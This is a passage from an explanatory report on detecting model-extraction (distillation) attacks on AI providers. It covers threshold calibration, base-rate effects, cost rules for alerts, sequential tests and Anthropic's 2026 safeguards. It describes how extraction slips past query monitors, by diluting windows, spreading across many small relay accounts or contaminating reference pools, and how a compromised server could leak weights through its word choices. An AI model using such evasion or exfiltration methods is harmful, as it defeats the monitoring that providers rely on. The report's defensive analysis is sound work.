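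The cases also have to be independent, which they rarely are in published tests. Juuti and colleagues simulated 15 honest customers for each of their two models. At the thresholds that produced no false alarms, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 18 per cent on the false-alarm rate per customer. Counting the 1,800 chunks from those customers instead would lower the bound to about 0.2 per cent, but the chunks are not independent, because PRADA scores each one together with the same customer's earlier queries. Five of the 15 customers sent random pixels, and for the ten who sent actual pictures the bound is 26 per cent. The researchers also used the same simulated customers to show which values of the threshold δ avoid false alarms, so the absence of false alarms is not an independent test of those values.

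Liu, Guo and Dong scored 2,100 legitimate windows, and six raised an alert. Many of these windows must have shared queries. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries each contain 75,000 queries, and they came from a fifth of each dataset, so any dataset with fewer than 375,000 queries had to repeat some. The 1,000 comparisons behind each threshold also reused one pool. Using only 100 comparisons hardly changed the results, since drawing again from the same pool adds no new customers.

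A threshold can also fail on fresh samples from the dataset used to set it. In the same study, the adapted version of SEAT flagged an average of 44 per cent of legitimate windows of news articles, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across three random splits of the data. A provider should therefore calibrate on several splits and check how much the false-positive rate varies before relying on a threshold.

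### When normal traffic changes

A threshold set at a percentile of past scores reflects the period those scores came from. Nixon and colleagues show how much usage can change in a year. The median answer on their platform shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, and newer users tended to send longer prompts than earlier users. DeepSeek models dominated the early months, then lost share to newer models. The number of models used per day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400, then fell somewhat. The records contain no prompts, so they do not show how much the subjects of the queries changed, but a score that used prompt length or choice of model would have drifted.

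A product launch can cause the same problem within days. If a provider releases a programming assistant, thousands of legitimate customers may start sending code that the reference pool doesn't contain. Their scores rise together, and the old threshold flags many of them. Legitimate customers also move suddenly to a new model on launch day, a pattern that CNAS lists among the possible signs of distillation.

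Traffic that mixes many customers can drift even if no customer changes what they ask. According to *ServeGen*, changes in the request rates of a few top clients largely explain the shifts in the overall workload. If one client's share of the queries rises from 10 to 20 per cent, every mixed window contains more of that client's material. The MMD detector might flag this change, since it responded to additions of about that size in the tests.

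Liu, Guo and Dong recommend recalculating the threshold regularly, monitoring for drift and testing on recent legitimate traffic. Their experiments used fixed datasets, so they do not show how often a provider should do this. A harm-based threshold is less sensitive to customers' habits because it depends on how good a copy an attacker could make from the answers. The provider still has to remeasure the corresponding status when it replaces the model or when a more efficient attack appears.

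### Extraction in the reference traffic

Frequent updates also carry a risk, because recent traffic may include undetected extraction. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into their reference pool and recalculated the threshold. They report results for one random split, on which the clean pool gave a false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent.

| Extraction in the reference pool | Legitimate windows flagged | Windows with 5% extraction flagged | Windows with 10% extraction flagged |
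|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0% |

At 5 per cent contamination, the detector treated a mixture of 95 per cent legitimate use and 5 per cent extraction as normal, so it passed windows with that mixture and flagged most clean windows because they contained no extraction queries. It still flagged every window made up entirely of extraction queries at all four contamination levels.

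Contamination has a different effect when each window's score does not depend on the contaminated traffic. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies detectors that are trained on separate data and use the reference only to set the threshold. Suppose 1,000 past windows include 50 of extraction, which have the 50 highest scores, and the provider targets a 2 per cent false-positive rate by setting τ so that 20 windows exceed it. All 20 are extraction windows, and the other 30 extraction windows score below τ, so the provider would miss about 60 per cent of similar extraction in future. The false-positive rate would also fall well below the target.

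Bashari and colleagues derive a bound on the false-positive rate for this case:

false-positive rate ≤ α − (n_1 / (n_0 + 1)) × (1 − α − F_1),

where n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of legitimate and extraction windows in the reference, and F_1 is the expected share of those extraction windows that score no higher than τ. In the example, this is 0.02 − (50/951) × (0.98 − 0.60), or almost zero. If the extraction windows score lower than the legitimate ones, the term in the last bracket becomes negative and the false-positive rate can exceed its target.

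Deleting the highest scores as a precaution can do more harm than the contamination. If none of the 1,000 windows is extraction and the provider deletes the top 50, the 98th percentile of the remaining 950 is the 931st-lowest score. Of the original 1,000 legitimate windows, 69 score above that threshold, so the false-positive rate is about 6.9 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

Bashari and colleagues instead have someone inspect a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments on real datasets, this improved detection without noticeably raising the false-positive rate. However, those datasets came with correct labels, while a provider's staff may not be able to tell from the prompts why a customer sent them. The requests that Moonshot relayed from its own users could pass such an inspection and stay in the reference pool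 as examples of legitimate use.

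## False alarms for legitimate heavy users against missed extraction

A heavy user here is a legitimate customer whose query volume or regularity resembles extraction. Such a customer can trigger an alert and remain under suspicion even after staff have read the prompts.

Large providers have many heavy users. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from more than 950 in the previous twelve. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million. An alert set at $100,000 of spending would flag all 11,900 and miss small accounts like those in the Moonshot relay. An alert on sudden growth would also flag many honest customers, because Anthropic's existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as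 a year earlier.

### Five customers who can look like thieves

The table lists five legitimate customers who are hard to tell from a thief. The middle column is based on how each metric works, not on tests with real customers.

| Customer | Metrics likely to raise an alert | What separates the customer from a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Firm benchmarking models | similarity between queries; sudden move to a new model | it scores the answers and doesn't train on them |
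| Batch job that labels millions of records | query count; similarity between queries | the records come from its own business, and so does the need for labels |
| Academic study | distance from normal traffic; filters for requests to reveal reasoning | purpose, and sometimes the provider's consent |
| Reseller that pools many end users | query count; coverage of the input range | a contract that allows resale, and what the end users do |
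| Customer distilling with permission | extraction status, and possibly all the others | the permission |

A firm that compares models before buying sends each one the same few thousand questions in the same template, often on the day a model comes out. The answers would make useful training data, since 1,000 exchanges were enough to improve a small model in the simulated campaigns described earlier. The provider can check the flagged prompts against public test sets, but a match doesn't show what the firm does with the answers, and a firm with private questions would produce no match.

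A reviewer who can read the prompts in a batch job may be able to tell extraction from legitimate use. Zhipu's cleaning job used text it had already extracted, while a retailer's records are messages from its customers. The retailer could still train a small classifier on a million stored labels, which would distill one narrow ability. Whether this breaks the contract depends on the wording. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* refers to commercial terms that restrict the development of competing AI models, and a classifier that sorts one shop's messages hardly competes with Claude.

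Academic researchers often send inputs that ordinary customers never would. Someone who studies whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour has to ask for that reasoning, as a distiller does. Researchers who study extraction collect answers and train copies on them, so their traffic can match a thief's exactly.

Some resellers are routing services such as OpenRouter and Eden AI, which, as CNAS explains, give application developers one connection to models from many providers. Developers use them to choose the best or cheapest model for each query and to keep working during a provider's outage. The provider sees one large customer whose queries cover many subjects. An honest reseller may have an end user who is extracting the model, and banning the reseller would cut off all its other users. Anthropic also describes proxy services that resell Claude to laboratories in China, where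 the company doesn't offer commercial access. An authorised reseller and an unauthorised proxy can send much the same traffic, so the provider has to check the contract and ask who the end users are.

A customer who distils with permission is copying part of the model, so a high extraction status is accurate. The provider can record which model, skill and volume the permission covers, and raise an alert only when the customer goes beyond them. If the provider stopped monitoring the account altogether, it would also miss extraction by anyone who stole the account's key.

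### How rare extraction makes most alerts wrong

The base rate is the share of monitored accounts that are extracting a model. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and a provider has 100,000 accounts, so 100 are extracting. If the detection rate is 90 per cent, the provider catches 90 of them. The share of correct alerts then depends on the false-positive rate per account.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
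|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching more of the extracting accounts barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If the provider caught all 100 at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, that share would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a positive test without considering how rare the thing it detects is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

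Axelsson then assumed a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million would be evidence of a break-in. Even a monitor that caught all of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and he expected that everyone would stop reacting to them. Too many false alarms therefore also lead to missed break-ins, because real alarms are ignored along with the false ones.

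Axelsson called his starting probabilities subjective, and a model provider's are too, because it can't count the extraction it misses. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the share of accounts that are extracting. At a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 48 per cent of alerts are correct if 1 account in 100 is extracting, but only 0.9 per cent are if 1 in 10,000 is.

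The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, measures the strength of an alert separately from the base rate. Multiplying the odds of extraction before the alert by this ratio gives the odds after it. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is 90, so odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, a probability of about 8 per cent. At those starting odds, at least half the alerts are correct only if the ratio is 999 or more.

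The next table applies this calculation to results reported earlier by Mei and colleagues (for ADD+) and by Liu, Guo and Dong (for the others), again with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Share of alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, text windows with 5% extraction | 59.0% | 0.3% | about 200 | about 16% |
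| ADD+, digit classifier attacked with clothing pictures | 100% | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| Adapted PRADA, text windows of pure extraction | 77.8% | 7.3% | 11 | 1% |
| Adapted SEAT, text windows of pure extraction | 100% | 13.6% | 7 | 0.7% |
| Original PRADA, text streams | 49.0% | 51.6% | 0.95 | 0.1% |

With any of these detectors, fewer than one alert in five would be correct. The calculation treats each window or stream as an account, and a higher false-positive rate per account would further lower the share of correct alerts.

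### A rule for when an alert is worth its cost

Alerts may still be useful even if few of them are correct, provided that the harm from a missed extraction, C_M, is much greater than the harm from a false alarm, C_F. Let p be the base rate of extracting accounts. For an account with score S, let the likelihood ratio L be the share of extracting accounts with that score divided by the share of legitimate accounts with it. The odds that the account is extracting are L × p/(1 − p).

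If the provider raises an alert, it incurs C_F when the account is legitimate. If it does nothing, it incurs C_M when the account is extracting. An alert has the lower expected cost if

P(extracting | S) × C_M > P(legitimate | S) × C_F.

Dividing both sides by P(legitimate | S) × C_M leaves the odds of extraction on the left and C_F/C_M on the right. The provider should therefore raise an alert if

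L > ((1 − p)/p) × (C_F/C_M).

With p = 0.001 and a miss treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 999/100, or about 10. An account exactly at this limit has only a 1 per cent chance of extracting, but the provider would still flag it because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable if an alert means that someone spends ten minutes reading the account's prompts. If it means closing the account, a false alarm does much more harm, and the ratio of 100 is far too high.

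The following invented scores show the rule at work on the 100,000 accounts.

| Score | Legitimate accounts | Extracting accounts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an account is extracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94,905 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005% |
| Raised | 3,996 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| High | 899 | 30 | 33 | 3% |
| Very high | 100 | 50 | 500 | 33% |

With a limit of 10, the provider would flag accounts with high or very high scores, catching 80 of the 100 extracting accounts and flagging 999 legitimate ones. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit would be 100. The provider would then flag only accounts with very high scores, catching 50 extracting accounts and flagging 100 legitimate ones.

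### Who bears the costs

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but even that is hard to estimate. The cost of a false alarm depends on the customer and on what the provider does next. A customer may never notice a review. But if the provider suspends the account, a retailer's messages go unsorted, and a company whose product runs on the model may have nothing to sell until access returns. The provider loses staff time, fees and perhaps the customer, but it doesn't bear the customer's losses. If it counts only its own costs, it will set the threshold too low.

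The harm from a missed extraction is more uncertain. CNAS explains that measuring what distillation contributed to a rival's model would require training the model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the rival's starting model nor its data, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The rival's model might also have done well on the same skills because the rival chose to invest in them.

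CNAS nevertheless thinks the evidence is strong enough for governments to act, and argues that the harm extends to national security. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. A provider that accepts CNAS's view would choose a much higher C_M, and so a lower threshold, than one that shares Sokhansanj's doubts.

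The harm is also hard to divide among accounts. Closing one account in the Moonshot relay would have prevented about 56 exchanges, which are worth little by themselves. The account is much more useful as a lead to the other 5,379 accounts. A provider that assigns the full harm of a campaign to each account would accept far too many false alarms.

A provider earns money from an extraction it misses, because the thief pays for the queries, unless the account runs on stolen credentials. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers all violations, so extraction may be a small part of it. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion, these customers brought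 in between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A provider therefore has a financial reason to tolerate some misuse, apart from wanting to avoid false alarms.

### Several responses and several thresholds

A provider with only one response, such as a ban, must either ban many honest customers or miss most extraction. If it also has milder responses, it can set a separate threshold for each. For each response, the table gives an invented cost of a false alarm, as a share of the cost of a miss, and the likelihood ratio that the cost rule would require at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

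| Response | Cost to provider and honest customer, as a share of the cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio required | Chance of extraction at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | 1/100 | 10 | 1% |
| Identity check | 1/50 | 20 | 2% |
| Slower service | 1/20 | 50 | 5% |
| Reduced output | 1/10 | 100 | 9% |
| Ban | 1 | 999 | 50% |

The ratios assume that each response stops the extraction completely, but slowing the service only delays it. If slowing the service prevents a fifth of the harm, the provider should divide C_M by five, which raises the required ratio from 50 to 250. A provider may also want to be far more than 50 per cent sure before banning an account, and can express this by treating a wrongful ban as more harmful than a miss. If a wrongful ban is nine times as harmful, the provider should ban an account only when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be extracting.

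In the invented example above, even an account with a very high score is only 33 per cent likely to be extracting the model. By these figures, the provider could reduce the output it gives the account or check the holder's identity, but shouldn't ban the account.

Milder responses, such as an identity check, can also supply new evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of extracting accounts fail the check and 2 per cent of legitimate ones do, a likelihood ratio of 30. Of the 150 accounts with very high scores, 30 extracting and two legitimate accounts would fail, so a failure would raise the chance of extraction from 33 to about 94 per cent. Among the accounts with high scores, 18 of each kind would fail, so the chance of extraction after a failure would be 50 per cent. This assumes that the check and the score err independently. If legitimate customers who score high also tend to struggle to prove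 who they are, as a small foreign start-up might, a failure is weaker evidence.

Waiting for further alerts is another option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals in systems where few users are hackers. Acting on every signal in such systems is costly because most signals are false, but ignoring them all makes the detection system useless. Two independent alerts, each with a likelihood ratio of 90, would have a combined ratio of 8,100 and make extraction 89 per cent likely.

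But a heavy user's alerts are seldom independent. A batch job that triggers one tonight will probably trigger another tomorrow for the same reason, so the second adds almost no evidence. An identity check or a question about the customer's purpose would add more. Waiting for a second alert also gives a real thief time to continue, and repeated checks of the query records produce more false alarms.

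Providers already use responses of different severity. The proof-of-work scheme described earlier slows service gradually, and B4B adds more noise to the answers as coverage grows. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic uses bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers.

### Anthropic's figures of October 2026

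On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the number of Claude's reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic said the system's false-positive rate was less than 0.1 per cent and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns.

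These are Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so any it misses is absent from both the earlier and the later count. The measurements also cover only its own platform, and distillers may have moved to another provider. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

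The false-positive rate applies to a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, not to a metric of volume, coverage or similarity between queries. The low rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many heavy users a usage metric would flag. A retailer that asks only for a topic label has little reason to trigger the classifier, however many messages it sends, but a volume alert could flag it every day. A distiller who collects only ordinary answers also isn't making the kind of request the classifier looks for.

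Press accounts give the rate without a unit, but it is probably per request, since the classifier examines requests. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an application that sends 50,000 requests a day could then lose up to 50 of them, if its requests were typical. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because one phrase in an application's instructions can affect every request. In its developer documentation, Anthropic warns that wording which triggers a refusal, such as a request for a running log of the model's reasoning, can sit in a tool description or a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application sends with each request). Customers can still ask for a short explanation or a summary of the model's actions.

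According to these accounts, Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate alongside the false-positive rate, so the share of correct blocks can't be calculated from them. If 1 request in 1,000 was an extraction request and the classifier caught 90 per cent of those, about 47 per cent of its blocks would be correct. Distillers send requests in bulk, so the true proportion of extraction requests could be well above 1 in 1,000, which would raise the share of correct blocks.

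The fall in harvested reasoning also can't be credited to the classifier alone, because Anthropic introduced several measures together. It banned accounts faster, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. It also restricted how customers can move and reuse the model's reasoning. Applications send earlier reasoning back to Claude in encrypted form so that it can continue a conversation. For affected accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before that reasoning have changed. A developer can drop the old reasoning and continue, but Claude then answers without it. Honest developers had to adapt their software to this rule even if no classifier flagged them, and the false-positive rate doesn't include that extra work.

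Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. The lost revenue is a cost of enforcement, but it would have come from accounts the company judged to be malicious, so it doesn't show how much business the company lost from honest customers.

### Paying for blocked requests

KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output. These charges apply only to biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, the categories where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If it blocks an answer midway, the customer pays for the input and for the part already delivered.

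The charge makes repeated probing more expensive, as the proof-of-work puzzles did. A thief who sends a million blocked requests pays a substantial amount, while an honest customer with one blocked request pays very little. Heavy users are again the difficult case, because if an automated job contains a phrase that triggers the classifier, the customer pays for every refusal until someone notices the errors and rewrites the phrase.

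The charge also weakens the provider's incentive to avoid false alarms, because the provider still collects a fee when it would normally lose a sale. Refunding the fee for confirmed mistakes would restore that incentive. Anthropic tells developers to contact support with the request's identifier if a reworded request still fails, which gives them a way to dispute a refusal.

### Objections, bans and appeals

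One well-documented objection was that people developing their own AI could receive weaker answers without knowing why. Fortune (2026) reported that, in June 2026, researchers found in the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access.

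Answering flagged requests with a weaker model without telling the user can help the provider, because a thief who doesn't know about the switch may go on collecting poorer answers. But an honest researcher won't know either, and may publish measurements of the wrong model. Users also can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, so the provider loses a way to discover its mistakes. After the complaints, Anthropic told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. The restriction remained, and Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work could trigger it.

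There is much less evidence about wrongful bans. In AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, a customer describes losing his account on the night of 1 October for "unusual activity". He says he always connected from the same Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card, both from countries where Anthropic sells its services. Anthropic rejected his appeal in less than three days without explaining what had been unusual. He guesses that Anthropic banned him by mistake in its campaign against distillers, but only his side of the story is public.

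Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) mentions a user who says he lost access after using Claude for reverse engineering, the analysis of how existing software works, and later regained it. The article also describes a developer who continued with an older model after Claude Opus 5.5 stopped him from checking his own software. Neither case involves safeguards against extraction. If the first user's account is accurate, Anthropic does reverse some decisions.

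A few public complaints can't show how common wrongful bans are. Banned customers may not know which rule they triggered, and guilty customers have reason to claim innocence. Counting successful appeals would give a minimum number of mistakes, since some honest customers leave without appealing. A provider could learn more by giving a random sample of its bans to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that security researchers should analyse false positives as closely as real attacks. For a model provider, that would mean recording what kind of customer each false alarm affected, because an average rate of 0.1 per cent could conceal a rate of 20 per cent among benchmarking firms.

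## When to run the check: fixed intervals, query counts or every query

The timing of checks affects how much a thief can collect before an alert and how many false alarms a heavy user receives. Kesarwani and colleagues let the model's owner run the check at fixed time intervals or after a set number of answered queries. PRADA checks at every query once it has enough distances to score.

A provider that schedules checks by query count should keep a separate count for each account. Suppose a model answers 10 million queries a day and the provider checks every account after each million. A customer who sends 50,000 queries a day can collect about 5,000 answers between checks, and more on days when other customers send fewer queries.

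### Two accounts on three schedules

The table compares the schedules for an account that sends 50,000 queries a day and one that sends 30.

| Schedule | 50,000 a day: checks per day | 50,000 a day: most answers between checks | 30 a day: time between checks | 30 a day: most answers between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 1 | 50,000 | 1 day | 30 |
| Every 1,000 queries | 50 | 1,000 | 33 days | 1,000 |
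| Every query | 50,000 | 1 | 48 minutes | 1 |

A daily check works poorly for the large account, which can receive 50,000 answers between checks, when 500 were enough to make a fairly accurate copy of the handwritten-digit classifier. Checking every 1,000 queries limits this to 1,000 answers, however fast the customer sends queries. It also makes a harm-based threshold easier to set, because the maximum rise in extraction status between checks no longer depends on the customer's speed.

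For the small account, the count trigger first fires after 33 days. A daily check runs sooner but covers only 30 new queries. PRADA gives no score for so few queries, and the MMD detector of Liu, Guo and Dong misses most diluted extraction even in windows of 100 queries.

The provider can combine the two triggers. It checks an account after n new queries or after a time T, whichever comes first, and skips the check if nothing new has arrived. An account that sends r queries a day can then collect at most

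min(n, r × T)

answers between checks. With n = 1,000 and T = one day, the limit is 1,000 for the large account and 30 for the small one.

Each check should cover the account's most recent queries, up to a limit of 1,500, including those that earlier checks scored. The small account has sent 120 queries after four days, which is enough for PRADA, and reaches the limit after 50 days. An account that sends six queries a day, the average in the Moonshot relay, would need 250 days to reach it, so the provider has to pool queries from several such accounts.

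Carrying queries forward can also hide a sudden change. If someone steals the key of a customer whose window is full and sends 75 extraction queries, they make up only 5 per cent of the 1,500 in the window. They make up 75 per cent of a second window that holds only the latest 100 queries. A provider that scores both windows can detect slow extraction and sudden theft, but each honest customer then has two chances of triggering a false alarm.

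Each window should also overlap the previous one. If windows of 1,500 queries follow one another end to end, a burst of extraction may be split between two of them. If a new window starts every 750 queries, any burst of up to 750 lies entirely within at least one window, but the number of checks doubles.

A provider should expect to lose at least the answers it gives between two checks, and more if a check misses the extraction. If each check detects an extraction with probability d, and the misses are independent, detection takes 1/d checks on average. With d = 50 per cent and a check every 1,000 queries, a thief who starts just after a check collects about 2,000 answers. In practice the loss may be larger, because queries that looked ordinary at one check will probably look ordinary at the next.

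### How false alarms accumulate

If each check has a false-positive rate of α and the checks are independent, the probability that an honest customer receives at least one alert in m checks is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If each check has a 1 per cent chance of falsely flagging an honest customer, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for that customer in a year is 41 per cent with weekly checks and 97 per cent with daily checks.

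*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports a similar accumulation of false alarms on real chat traffic, where each weekly check covered a whole group of users. The target false-alarm rate was 1 per cent per check, but about a quarter of the simulated runs without extraction raised an alarm within 16 weeks. With independent checks at exactly 1 per cent, 15 per cent of runs would have done so. The actual rate was nearer 1.8 per cent a week, which gives 25 per cent over 16 independent checks.

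The results of repeated checks on an honest account are rarely independent. In the extreme case, the same 1 per cent of honest customers would trigger an alert every week and the other 99 per cent never would. The provider would still receive 52 false alarms a year for every 100 honest accounts, but all 52 would concern the same customer.

When checks run after a set number of queries, heavy users get most of these false alarms. At one of the thresholds that Juuti and colleagues tried on traffic signs, PRADA flagged 0.6 per cent of 50-query chunks from honest customers. An honest customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks, can therefore expect 0.72 false alarms. At the same rate, the account with 50,000 queries a day would have six flagged chunks a day, and the one with 30 queries a day would have about 1.3 a year. A daily check with a 0.6 per cent false alarm rate would give each account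 about 2.2 false alarms a year.

### Dividing the allowed error among the checks

The provider can choose the false-positive rate it will accept over a year and divide it equally among the checks. With a yearly limit of 1 per cent and 52 checks, each check can have a false-positive rate of about 0.019 per cent. This works even if the checks are dependent, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

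Monitoring usually has no planned end. The provider can then give check number i a share of

α_i = α / (i(i + 1)).

The first check receives half of α, the second a sixth and the 52nd about 1/2,756. The shares never add up to more than α, however many checks follow.

The method becomes impractical for heavy users. An account that sends 50,000 queries a day and is checked every 1,000 queries has 18,250 checks a year, so each check is allowed a false alarm probability of only about 1 in 1.8 million. To set a threshold that strict by ranking a new score against past ones, the provider would need about 1.8 million scores from legitimate use.

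Judging each check separately also wastes evidence. An account could score just below the threshold every week for a year without raising an alert, although an honest customer would be very unlikely to produce such a series. Liu, Guo and Dong mention that a real deployment could accumulate evidence across windows, but they didn't test this.

### Adding up evidence query by query

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, combines weak evidence in a running total. It requires an estimate of how likely each query x would be from an honest customer, P_0(x), and from a thief, P_1(x). After n queries, the total is

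Λ_n = Σ ln(P_1(x_i) / P_0(x_i)).

The monitor raises an alert when Λ_n reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the account when Λ_n falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Between these limits, it waits for the next query. Here α is the allowed probability of accusing an honest customer, and β is the allowed probability of clearing a thief.

Suppose that 10 per cent of honest customers' queries and 14.5 per cent of a thief's ask for a worked solution. Each query that asks for one adds ln(14.5/10), or 0.37, to the total, and any other query subtracts 0.05. On average, the total rises by 0.010 per query for a thief and falls by 0.009 per query for an honest customer. These amounts are in nats, the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms.

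If the provider intends to keep watching until it catches the thief, the average number of queries needed is approximately

ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the average evidence per query. With D = 0.01 nats and an allowed error of 0.1 per cent, this is 6.9 / 0.01, or about 690 queries. The account with 50,000 queries a day would send that many in 20 minutes, and the one with 30 would take 23 days. If the provider accepts a 10 per cent chance of clearing a thief, the average falls to about 590.

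These are averages, and single cases vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 390 queries in this example. A monitor that updates the total only every 1,000 queries also can't raise an alert before the thousandth.

Weaker evidence delays the alert but doesn't prevent it. If only half of the account's queries belong to the extraction and the rest are ordinary, 12.25 per cent of all its queries ask for a worked solution. The evidence falls to about 0.0026 nats per query, and even the best test needs about 2,600 queries to raise the alert. By then the thief has collected about 1,300 useful answers instead of 690, but has also had to pay for about 1,300 useless ones.

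The calculation assumes that all honest customers behave alike. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a provider with several kinds of honest customer should measure D against the kind whose queries most resemble the thief's. If a benchmarking firm also asks for worked solutions in 14.5 per cent of its queries, D is zero and no number of queries will separate the firm from the thief on this feature, so the provider would need to measure something else.

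### When an honest account changes hands

Wald's test suits an account that has been either honest or extracting from the start. If someone steals an honest customer's key, the customer's past queries delay the alert. In the example, the total is about −90 after 10,000 honest queries, and the thief would need to make about 9,700 queries to raise it to the alert level.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

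S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + ln(P_1(x_n) / P_0(x_n))).

The monitor raises an alert when S_n reaches a limit h. A thief who takes over a customer's account starts with S_n close to zero, whatever the customer did before.

A total that keeps restarting will eventually reach any limit by chance, so CUSUM doesn't have a fixed lifetime probability of a false alarm. The provider instead chooses the average run length, which is the average number of honest queries before a false alarm. For independent queries and a limit of h, this is at least e^h. The average detection delay is roughly h/D, so lengthening the run between false alarms adds only a little delay.

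The table shows this for the two accounts, again with 0.01 nats per query.

| Account | Desired average time between false alarms | Limit h | Average delay in queries | Average delay in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a day | 1 year | 9.3 | about 930 | 31 days |
| 30 a day | 100 years | 13.9 | about 1,390 | 46 days |
| 50,000 a day | 1 year | 16.7 | about 1,670 | 48 minutes |
| 50,000 a day | 100 years | 21.3 | about 2,130 | 61 minutes |

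With 100,000 honest accounts, an average of 100 years between false alarms on each account still means about 1,000 false alarms a year. The provider can give heavy and light users the same yearly false-alarm rate by setting the limit h separately for each. An alert then takes several hundred more queries under the heavy user's limit than under the light user's, but a heavy user sends that many in minutes.

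### Tests that remain valid whenever the provider looks

CUSUM and Wald's test both require a model of the thief's queries, which the provider rarely has. A more flexible approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the customer's honesty. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each query. It may choose any bet, provided that the stake doesn't grow on average when the customer is honest. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then states that

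P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the provider raises an alert when the stake reaches 1,000, the probability that an honest account ever triggers one is at most 0.1 per cent. This holds whether the provider checks once a year or after every query, and whether or not it decided in advance when to stop. The limit applies to each account separately, so the provider could still expect up to 100 of 100,000 honest accounts to trigger an alert.

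*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies this idea to a different kind of theft, in which a compromised server leaks a model's weights by encoding them in the choice of words in its answers. The owner replays each prompt on a trusted server and looks for differences between the two answers. Small numerical variations cause some differences even on an uncompromised server, so a single difference is weak evidence of a leak.

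After each response, the monitor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(A − q),

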